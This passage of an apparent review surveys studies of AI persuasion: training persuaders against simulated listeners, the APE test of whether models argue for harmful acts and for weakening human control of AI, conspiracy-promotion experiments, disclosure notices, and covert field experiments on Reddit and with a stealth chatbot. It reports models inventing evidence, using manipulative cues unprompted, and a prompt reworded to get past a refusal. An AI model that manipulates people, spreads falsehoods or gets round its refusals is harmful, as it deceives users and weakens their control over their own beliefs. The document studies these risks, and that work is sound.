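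The table shows how many points the small model gained over three rounds, before and after training with one of the two algorithms tested. The other algorithm gave similar results.

| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the listener used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training brought the small model close to the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama, which gained 0.42 points, but left it far behind DeepSeek-R1. The improvement also appeared with listeners not used in training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one listener, though it may still have learned quirks that many language models share.

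The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Even before training, the small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. A gain of 1.3 points is therefore weak evidence of a persuader's ability unless the listener is specified, and neither figure measures how far a person would have moved.

Cheng and You used people only as reviewers, paying 45 of them to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener had reacted reasonably. The reviewers approved of the direction of the listener's response in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. The listener therefore seemed plausible, but the researchers didn't measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' own opinions.

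Cheng and You acknowledged that persuasive technology is dual-use and called for safeguards and regulation. They said their work focused on truthful persuasion that benefits the listener, in keeping with the theory. However, their reward depended only on the listener's rating, with no check on accuracy. In a transcript they published, DeepSeek-R1 defended its claim with a series of exact percentages. A model would have earned the same reward whether it invented such figures or looked them up.

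### Testing a claim of red-teaming

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Bayesian persuasion but tries to do without the prosecutor's obligation to report honestly. Instead, the persuader admits that it might be lying. For example, a car seller might say that if the car were bad, there would be an 80% chance of the seller hiding it.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance the car is good, and the seller then praises it. The seller praises every good car and 80% of bad ones, so the chance that this car is good rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The admission makes the praise informative. But nothing forces the seller to stick to 80%. If the seller praises every bad car, the praise is uninformative and the buyer should have stayed at 50%. A dishonest chatbot could use the method to gain trust it hadn't earned, which would be manipulation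 by the usual definition.

He and colleagues tried two versions, one that spelled out the calculation and one in everyday language. In a test on 1,000 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and both models worked out the probabilities themselves. The simulated listener agreed with the everyday version 98% of the time and with the calculation 89% of the time. Ordinary rhetoric succeeded 74% of the time and a simple request 62%.

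They also fine-tuned small models on about 1,700 of DeepSeek's successful attempts for each method. When they supplied the probabilities, a model with 0.6 billion parameters went from 51% to 95% with the calculation version.

In their discussion of ethics, He and colleagues call the framework a "red-teaming" tool that lets researchers measure and detect attempts at persuasion. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find weaknesses so that they can be fixed.

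This claim is partly right. He and colleagues tested what happened when the sums in the persuader's message were wrong or had nothing to do with the decision. Listeners that knew the theory agreed 80% of the time when the sums were correct, 75% when they were irrelevant and 56% when they were incorrect. A developer could use this test to check whether numbers persuade its own model too easily, and could train the model to do better.

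The claim about detection has much less evidence to support it. The main experiments didn't include a detector, or any harmless messages on which to measure false alarms. They did produce small models that were much better at persuading, so the work currently provides a means of attack and leaves the defence for someone else to build.

A small test by He and colleagues also shows a problem with automatic scores. They asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages without telling them which method had produced each one. The researchers preferred the Bayesian versions 63% of the time and liked the everyday version best overall. Four language models acting as judges tended to favour the version with calculations. Training on the models' verdicts would therefore have produced a persuader that people liked less.

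### Anthropic's dataset and its later uses

For their check, Singh and colleagues used data from a 2024 Anthropic study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Cheng and You also drew on for claims. Participants rated a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument written by a person or a model, and rated the claim again. Anthropic found that its Claude 3 Opus model could write arguments about as persuasive as human ones. According to Cheng and You, it also found that persuasiveness scores given by a model didn't correlate well with people's judgements.

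Anthropic made the claims, arguments and ratings public. Singh and colleagues used them for evaluation, and Cheng and You for both evaluation and training. In October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reported training a model on Anthropic's arguments, a more direct use of the data, and then testing the model on 835 American adults.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, then fine-tuned it on Anthropic's claims and arguments. Finally, they paired arguments about the same claim where one had raised a reader's rating by over two points more than the other, and trained the model to prefer the more successful argument.

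Each participant read texts from a single source on ten political questions. Texts from the conspiracy-trained model changed opinions by an average of 0.10 on the study's rating scale. The average change rose to 0.18 after the model was fine-tuned on Anthropic's arguments and to 0.19 after the third stage. It was 0.06 for neutral text and 0.05 for GPT-4.

The gain from fine-tuning was statistically significant and was largest among people who started out least sympathetic to the position. The third stage made no detectable difference. The data therefore helped train a model that changed people's opinions more, though the effects were small.

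It is less clear that the model learned persuasion specifically. The researchers compared a model trained on text from conspiracy websites with one that was then also trained to write arguments, and almost any collection of well-written arguments might have helped. They didn't test the original Llama model, which would have shown how much of the gain was recovery from the first stage. It is also surprising that GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, since it had changed people's minds in so many other studies. This suggests that something about the texts or the instructions made it less persuasive.

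This bears on the UK institute's decision to withhold its transcripts, because a small set of labelled data may be fairly safe to publish even when a large one isn't. Here, the useful part of Anthropic's data seems to have been the arguments, which anyone could have collected from a debating website. The ratings added nothing measurable, probably because individual changes of rating were too noisy to learn from, as in the institute's fine-tuning experiment. The institute's reward model did improve persuasion, but it learned from far more conversations.

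### How far automated tests agree

If persuasion benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) tested this by running nine published methods on the same fifteen models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two OpenAI models served as simulated listeners and judges wherever a method needed them.

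Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured agreement between the methods using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They excluded one method whose results were unstable. The average correlation between pairs of the other eight was 0.25.

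Chance doesn't explain why the methods ranked the models so differently. When the researchers split each method's test items in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation between methods only to 0.29. The methods broadly agreed that the smallest models were poor persuaders, but among the five most advanced models, which matter most for safety, the average correlation was 0.00.

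Dementaviciute and colleagues also asked whether the rankings reflected general capability more than persuasion. They gave every model two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, and averaged the results. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched this average. With fifteen models, a random order would usually give a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52.

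| What the model had to do | How the method scored it | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Win support for a social or political claim | Listener's stated support | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | AI judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Listener's stated intention | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Model trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
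| Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | Whether it happened | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | AI judge's rating | 0.50 |
| Trick the listener into giving money | Amount given | −0.04 |
| Convince the listener of a false fact | Listener's answer | −0.57 |

The method at the top of the table ranked the models more like the capability tests did than like any other persuasion method did. Some connection is expected because arguing well takes knowledge and reasoning, but a developer who saw this score rise would learn little except that the new model was more capable. When the researchers controlled for capability in all eight rankings, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

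The negative figure in the last row arose instead because capable models often declined to argue for the false fact. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its attempts, and the method counted most of these corrections as failures to persuade. When it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its low score therefore reflected a low propensity to persuade, despite considerable ability.

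Excluding direct refusals from all the methods raised the average correlation to 0.34, so refusals explain part of the disagreement but not most of it. The kind of task may also matter. Methods based on honest argument agreed moderately with one another, with an average correlation of 0.56, while the three manipulative tasks in the comparison agreed neither with those methods nor with each other. With only eight methods, this pattern could be a coincidence.

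Changing the simulated listener can also change the results of a single method. The test about eating meat used one character who was easy to persuade and one who was difficult, and the models' rankings with the two were somewhat opposite (a correlation of −0.30). Two other methods were less sensitive to the choice of listener. When the researchers replaced the OpenAI listener with a Claude model, the rankings stayed similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83).

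### What a weak score is worth to each side

None of this shows which of the nine methods, if any, predicts effects on people. A safety team that relies on one of them could approve a model that persuades poorly on that test but well on another, or one that merely refuses to take part. A jailbreak or further training might remove the refusals and leave the ability in place.

A weak score is also a problem for someone training a persuader, but a smaller one, because a score too weak to reassure a tester can still be slightly useful for training. Suppose a score has a correlation *r* with a message's real effect, and both follow a bell curve. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 12 drafts gets, on average, *r* times the benefit of picking the one that would work best. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 30% of the benefit. A tester who uses the same score to predict a message's effect explains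 only *r*², or 9%, of the variation, which narrows the margin of error by about 5%.

This calculation assumes light use of the score. Under intensive training, a model tends to find ways to raise the score that are unrelated to the goal, such as including sums that impress an AI judge. The score's connection to real effects can then disappear or even reverse, and the developer may not notice without testing the model on people.

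Attackers can often test persuasion on real people easily. A spammer or fraudster can send thousands of messages and count the replies or payments, so they need a benchmark only to suggest promising candidates. Safety researchers can run experiments with volunteers on ordinary political questions, but they can't ethically defraud people to test a model's skill at fraud. They therefore depend heavily on simulated listeners for the most harmful kinds of persuasion, the tasks on which Dementaviciute and colleagues found the least agreement.

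They recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, reporting refusals separately from success, and publishing general capability alongside the persuasion scores. They also plan to release their code, which would make it much easier for a small safety team to run many tests at once, but would also give people who want to train persuaders a convenient set of rewards. However, because the methods' results agree so little, a model trained to do well on one might not improve on the rest, and testing it on the others would be an easy way to check.

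## Tests of whether models agree to persuade and of what weakens the effect

GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on one of the nine benchmarks because it usually corrected the falsehood it was supposed to promote. Refusals like this distort measurements of skill, but they are worth measuring separately because a developer can train a model to refuse. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested a model's willingness to persuade, the accuracy of its claims, and what it has to tell users about its purpose, all of which a company or a lawmaker could change.

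### Scoring attempts instead of success

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which records whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether the listener changes their mind. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, worked on the test with university researchers.

They had practical reasons for this choice. Nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot can talk volunteers into terrorism, and simulated listeners are a poor guide to how people would react. An argument that fails with one listener might work on a more vulnerable one, and for serious crimes even a tiny success rate would be dangerous. Akbulut and colleagues add that trying to get around someone's judgement wrongs that person even if the attempt fails.

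APE contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The two harmless categories are facts (light travels faster than sound) and opinions (cake is better than pie). The other four cover controversial social and political questions, conspiracy theories, proposals to weaken human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as human trafficking and torture.

In each conversation, the model under test is told to persuade a user that the statement is right. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out doubtful, with a belief of 20 or less out of 100. After every reply, another copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and judges whether the model tried to persuade the user in its latest message. GPT-4o-mini checks for outright refusals. A reply can count as an attempt, a refusal or neither. Conversations last three rounds, but the main results come from the first reply.

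The judge answers only yes or no because it couldn't grade how hard a model was trying to persuade. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o how hard to try and asked the judge to infer the setting from the message. The judge was right 86% of the time with two settings, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred, which is hardly better than guessing. When three researchers labelled a sample of messages, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 84% of cases, and in 77% for the condemned acts. Replacing the judge with other models moved GPT-4o's results by up to about ten points but didn't change the overall pattern.

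### Attempts and refusals by model and topic

All three models tried to persuade on the harmless topics. The table shows the share of first replies that attempted persuasion on the other four categories. The figures come from a March 2026 rerun reported in *APE* by Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. Testing the three models cost about $16.

| Model | Conspiracy theories | Controversial questions | Weakening human control of AI | Condemned acts |
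|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 96% | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 13% | 61% | 20% | 0% |

Some other models argued for the condemned acts much more often. Kowal and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade on around 30% of these topics, and GPT-4o on most of them. In one full run, GPT-4o tried to persuade on 64% of the topics, refused on 28% and gave an unpersuasive reply on 8%.

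GPT-4o refused all 100 requests when the user asked for help with the same acts, although it had tried to persuade somebody else to commit 59 of them. Developers had evidently trained it to refuse to help with crimes, but this training didn't reliably extend to incitement.

APE tests only whether a model obeys an explicit instruction, so it would miss a model that manipulated people without being told to. Google has tested for some of this, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision.

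### Changes to models after APE

Kowal, Timm and colleagues sent early results from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published policies already ruled out much of this content. The paper reports that Google quickly started work on the problem. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on physical violence and the sexual abuse of minors about 50 percentage points less often than the May version. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never attempted persuasion on the condemned acts.

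The researchers credit their work with part of Google's improvement. Google may well have acted on the disclosure, but the June version came out only six weeks after the May one, and Gemini's scores have risen and fallen from release to release. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all the requests, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings.

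These results are good evidence that a developer can almost eliminate such attempts, and weaker evidence that APE caused any developer to do so. They also show that an improvement can disappear with the next release.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro despite its own finding about manipulative cues, because its threshold for concern depends mainly on whether a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. In a study of 610 people, it found no significant difference in how much Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. Google said it would explore further safeguards. An outside team tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful replies, which is much more reassuring than APE's result.

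Kowal and colleagues object that Google's study was too small to detect a difference. They note that on one measure the average odds of a change of opinion had more than doubled, and conclude that the newer model was probably more effective as well as more willing. The error bars on that measure were too wide to support that conclusion or to give much confidence that the two models were equally effective.

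APE gives a would-be manipulator a short instruction, a list of harmful statements and a guide to which models will comply. The guide is probably the most useful of these, at least until a developer fixes the model. Kowal and colleagues published the code and acknowledged that someone could use it to train models to argue for harmful acts. But the judge's score doesn't distinguish strong attempts from weak ones, so training on it would make a model more compliant without making it more persuasive.

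A manipulator may not need to train a model, since some freely available ones already comply. Begmuratov repeated part of the test during a five-week course in early 2026 and found that four such models argued for 85% to 100% of the conspiracy theories.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The same nine researchers also tested what happens when a model that complies with a request to persuade talks to people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers admitted only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

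The study had no control group that held a neutral conversation, so its results show how far people moved from their starting ratings, not how much of that change persuasion caused. The researchers left out a control group because people in earlier studies had barely changed their minds after talking about something unrelated.

In the second experiment, the researchers used the standard version of GPT-4o and allowed it to invent evidence. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where they asked it to, and average belief rose by 11.9 points. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.9 points. The difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without the usual safeguards and gave similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o offered no measurable protection in this case.

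True beliefs did have an advantage among the people who changed their minds most. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI model with web search checked its claims. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

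Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory. This happened 14.8% of the time. It often began to present accurate information and ended up making the opposite case, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. If *c* is the average rise in the remaining 85.2%, then

0.852 × *c* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes *c* about 7.8. GPT-4o was therefore noticeably less convincing even when it did as it was told. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about four points of the drop and the failure to argue for the theory for about three. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the second cause, but their figures suggest that both mattered.

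A model limited to accurate statements can still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In all three experiments, most of the claims supporting the theories were accurate. Among the conversations that argued for the theories, belief still rose in the quarter with the most accurate claims, by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. Fact-checkers would struggle to stop this because they check statements individually, and each of these would pass.

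An instruction to be accurate also protects people only if the chatbot's operator includes it. A propagandist would leave it out or tell the model to lie, as the researchers did in the other experiments. To stop a malicious operator, a developer would have to train the model to be accurate whatever its instructions, and even then the operator could switch to another model.

### GPT-5.2 and the other commercial models

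The fourth experiment showed that a developer can build in such resistance. Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence and used each company's default safety settings. The table shows the results when they told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations where it complied | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
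| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and explicitly refused in another 15.6%, so trying to use it to spread conspiracy theories reduced belief in them. Claude Opus 4.6 told far fewer lies than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro but still increased belief the most. This may be a coincidence, since so few models were tested, but it fits the UK institute's finding that allowing a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

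The results also show that a model's behaviour on one subject is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost never argued for the condemned acts in APE, yet its successor promoted conspiracy theories nearly every time. GPT-5.1 had refused only 15% to 20% of APE's requests about conspiracies and human control of AI, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly didn't comply. OpenAI may have changed its training, or GPT-5.2 may have complied less because its instruction allowed it to invent evidence, which APE's doesn't.

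The fourth experiment can't show why OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 as it did. It didn't prompt the change, because the model was already in use when Costello and colleagues tested it. OpenAI had received the APE results in 2025, but the researchers don't report that it acted on them in this case.

### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

Because the researchers were deliberately misleading people, they warned participants beforehand that the information might be inaccurate and corrected it before the participants left. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a statement that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o. This copy had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim.

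In the second experiment, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving people 3.2 points more sceptical than they were at the start. The beliefs that a chatbot creates in a few minutes are therefore not especially hard to reverse, at least at first. But the correction was immediate and compulsory, and the correcting model had access to the first model's messages. Someone misled by a covert chatbot would probably get none of this help, and the researchers didn't test whether a correction works as well a week later.

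People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points among those who heard the case against it. It rose by about nine points among those who heard Claude or Grok argue for it, though that rise could have been due to chance. If this holds on real platforms, chatbots that promote conspiracy theories may change what people believe more than what they post.

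Costello and colleagues published the conversations online and included their full instructions to the models in the paper's supplement. These conversations might seem more sensitive than the transcripts the UK institute withholds, since they show models arguing for mostly false beliefs. The release gives casual manipulators a tested set of instructions and shows which commercial models will follow them. It teaches skilled manipulators little, because conspiracy theorists have long known that selective use of true facts can work.

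### Telling users what the chatbot is for

If an operator can instruct a chatbot to persuade, another possible protection is to warn its users. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that knowledge makes a difference.

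In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the UK institute's most successful instruction word for word. The researchers chose policies on which the institute's models had changed many minds, so that there would be an effect for a warning to reduce.

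The participants formed three groups. The first saw no notice. The second saw a card before the conversation explaining that the chatbot was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout. The third saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had been instructed to change the participant's opinion and to conceal this aim. The added text also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions.

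| Notice | Average increase in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The chatbot is an AI with instructions to change your opinion | 6.3 |

All three groups talked with the same persuasive chatbot, so the figures are again changes from people's starting ratings. But the differences between the groups measure the effect of the notices. In the researchers' main analysis, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.06 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1). The additional information reduced the change by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

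The AI label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one that saw no notice, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. In the no-notice group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Knowing the chatbot's purpose seems to have made people more critical. They were more likely to report looking for flaws in its arguments, and they rated it as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also talked to it slightly longer than the group without a notice did, so the chatbot's smaller influence wasn't due to people leaving early.

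In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, warnings and "Sponsored" labels made little difference. Shoppers may have been less inclined to argue with a recommendation than people discussing politics, or the detail on the campaign card may have mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal them together, so they can't tell which part worked. People might also stop noticing such a card after seeing it many times.

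### Who would comply with a disclosure rule

Disclosing a model's purpose relies on the operator to report that purpose truthfully. A lawful campaign with a reputation to protect might do so, but a foreign influence operation wouldn't, and a dishonest company could describe its sales bot as a neutral adviser. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A company that hosts a model could in principle check the operator's description against the instructions the model receives, but nobody can do that when the model runs on the operator's own computer.

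People who saw the fuller notice considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties for the campaign, so even honest campaigns have a reason to disclose no more than the law requires. A campaign manager could learn from the study that adding the AI label does not measurably reduce influence, while admitting the purpose cuts it by about half. A manipulator would learn little else, since the UK institute had already published the instruction.

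The paper is dated 13 August, eleven days after Article 50 began to apply, so it came too late to influence the rule. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a better model, because it requires advertisers to identify their sponsors and explain how they target people. They don't report that any regulator has taken up the idea, and Costello and colleagues don't report any change in official guidance.

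### The persuasive systems these tests required

Kowal and colleagues could test willingness without persuading anyone or training a model to persuade. A low score is useful because it means an operator can't get harmful arguments from the model just by asking. But willingness is only part of the risk, and on most political questions companies want their models to be able to present a case.

Researchers needed a chatbot that could change minds to test accuracy instructions, corrections and disclosures. Commercial models given a paragraph or two of instructions were persuasive enough, so researchers didn't have to build a stronger one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused the UK institute's instruction, which is a clear case of published persuasion research helping to test a defence. Reusing it spared them the large experiments needed to find a strong instruction and let them compare their results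 with the earlier ones.

As models become less willing to persuade, researchers may need ways around refusals to run such experiments. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their chatbot in advance, it refused in five of ten trials to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". They changed the ending to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax", and the chatbot then argued for the flat tax in all ten trials.

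## Field experiments on persuasion outside the survey

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented their chatbot as part of a political campaign, but they had recruited everyone who talked to it. Most measurements of AI persuasion come from volunteers like these and show what happens once a conversation with a persuasive chatbot has begun. The warnings that cite these measurements are usually about voters and social media users who never asked for such a conversation. Two research teams have tried to measure persuasion in more ordinary conditions, and both hid the attempt from the people they were trying to persuade.

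### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to join debates on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans automated accounts and undisclosed AI. The researchers posted from dozens of accounts. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they reviewed the comments before posting them "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published."

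404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how researchers let AI accounts invent life stories. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This deceived anyone who believed these experiences were real, so the comments were manipulation by the usual definition, even if their arguments were good.

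The researchers measured success in deltas, symbols that a poster awards to a commenter who has changed or seriously challenged their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. The headline result, reported in PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

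These figures are hard to compare with a persuasive effect. A delta doesn't show how far an opinion moved or how long the change lasted. Many ordinary users post a quick objection, so an account that writes a full argument every time can outrank them without being exceptionally persuasive. The people posting had also asked to have their minds changed, which makes them at least as receptive as survey volunteers. The invented life stories may also explain part of the difference attributed to AI.

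Linch contrasts the 98th percentile with an OpenAI test in which contractors' ratings placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The contractors were judging how persuasive an argument looked, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such judgements rarely match how much a message changes minds. The gap between the two results therefore may not mean that laboratory tests underestimate models.

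### How Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. The moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million members on 26 April 2025 (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*) and called the project psychological manipulation. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks (The Express Tribune, *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*).

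The university stood by its approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". Reddit was next issuing formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

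The university said the researchers then decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Writers were still citing the 98th percentile result in October 2026, though there was no published paper to check it against.

Withholding the paper probably did little to hinder manipulators, who can copy the method with a fake biography and a chatbot. Defenders might have learned more from a full report. Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's story. Defenders would benefit from knowing how the filters detected those accounts and why they missed the other 13.

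### When a realistic test is itself covert persuasion

People respond differently when they know that somebody wants to change their minds, a problem the Zurich team shared with any realistic test of persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them roughly halved its influence. Researchers who want to know what covert persuasion can do therefore have a reason to conceal the attempt, which subjects participants to what the study was meant to warn about.

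Linch calls the Zurich study unethical but argues that this made it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't justify the experiment. Some forum members changed their minds partly because of invented experiences, and they may not have been able to find out for months. Costello and colleagues also had a model tell people falsehoods, but they warned participants beforehand and corrected the claims before anyone left.

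The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used the forum's data "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects." Archived debates avoid the ethical problem, but they are over, so nobody in them can still be persuaded. In the second field experiment, researchers instead asked people to consent to possible persuasion without telling them when it would happen or what it would be about.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

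In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The episode raised the possibility that a company could steer its users more discreetly. David Rand, who has co-authored several persuasion studies, told Futurism that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale".

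Velez and colleagues tested this possibility between June and October 2026. They built their own chatbot service, similar to ChatGPT, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. In all, 4,423 people enrolled. They used the service for four weeks, so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

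- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every citizen.
- A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

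The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to work in one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation turned to subjects such as jobs, money or automation. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark would seem natural. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

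### Consent without a described debriefing

Participants gave informed consent before they joined, and the researchers told them they might encounter persuasive information. Velez and colleagues list other disclosures, including the length of the study and the payments, but not the topic or the chatbot's role as persuader. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. The paper doesn't describe a debriefing, so participants may never have learned that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

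This is much better than the Zurich team's treatment of Reddit users, who had not agreed to take part, but weaker than the practice in most survey experiments. The difference matters most for the team's July pilot, which included all 4,423 people who had enrolled. For half of them, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. It was instructed not to volunteer any harms and to drop the argument if someone seemed distressed.

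Compared with people who heard a balanced account, these participants moved 0.17 standard deviations towards the favourable view. A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's scores. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey. So for several weeks, some people saw a possible health risk slightly more favourably because of a chatbot they had reason to trust.

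### The results of the eight-week experiment

The stealth chatbot barely changed opinions, while the single open conversation changed them about ten times as much.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Same change on a 0 to 100 scale (points) | about 1 | about 12 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
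| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 12-point effect is close to the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in Britain, so the survey method gave its usual result with these participants. The stealth effect just reached significance in the preregistered one-sided test. Its 95% interval ran from about zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate. The one-point change in support for monthly payments was not significant by itself.

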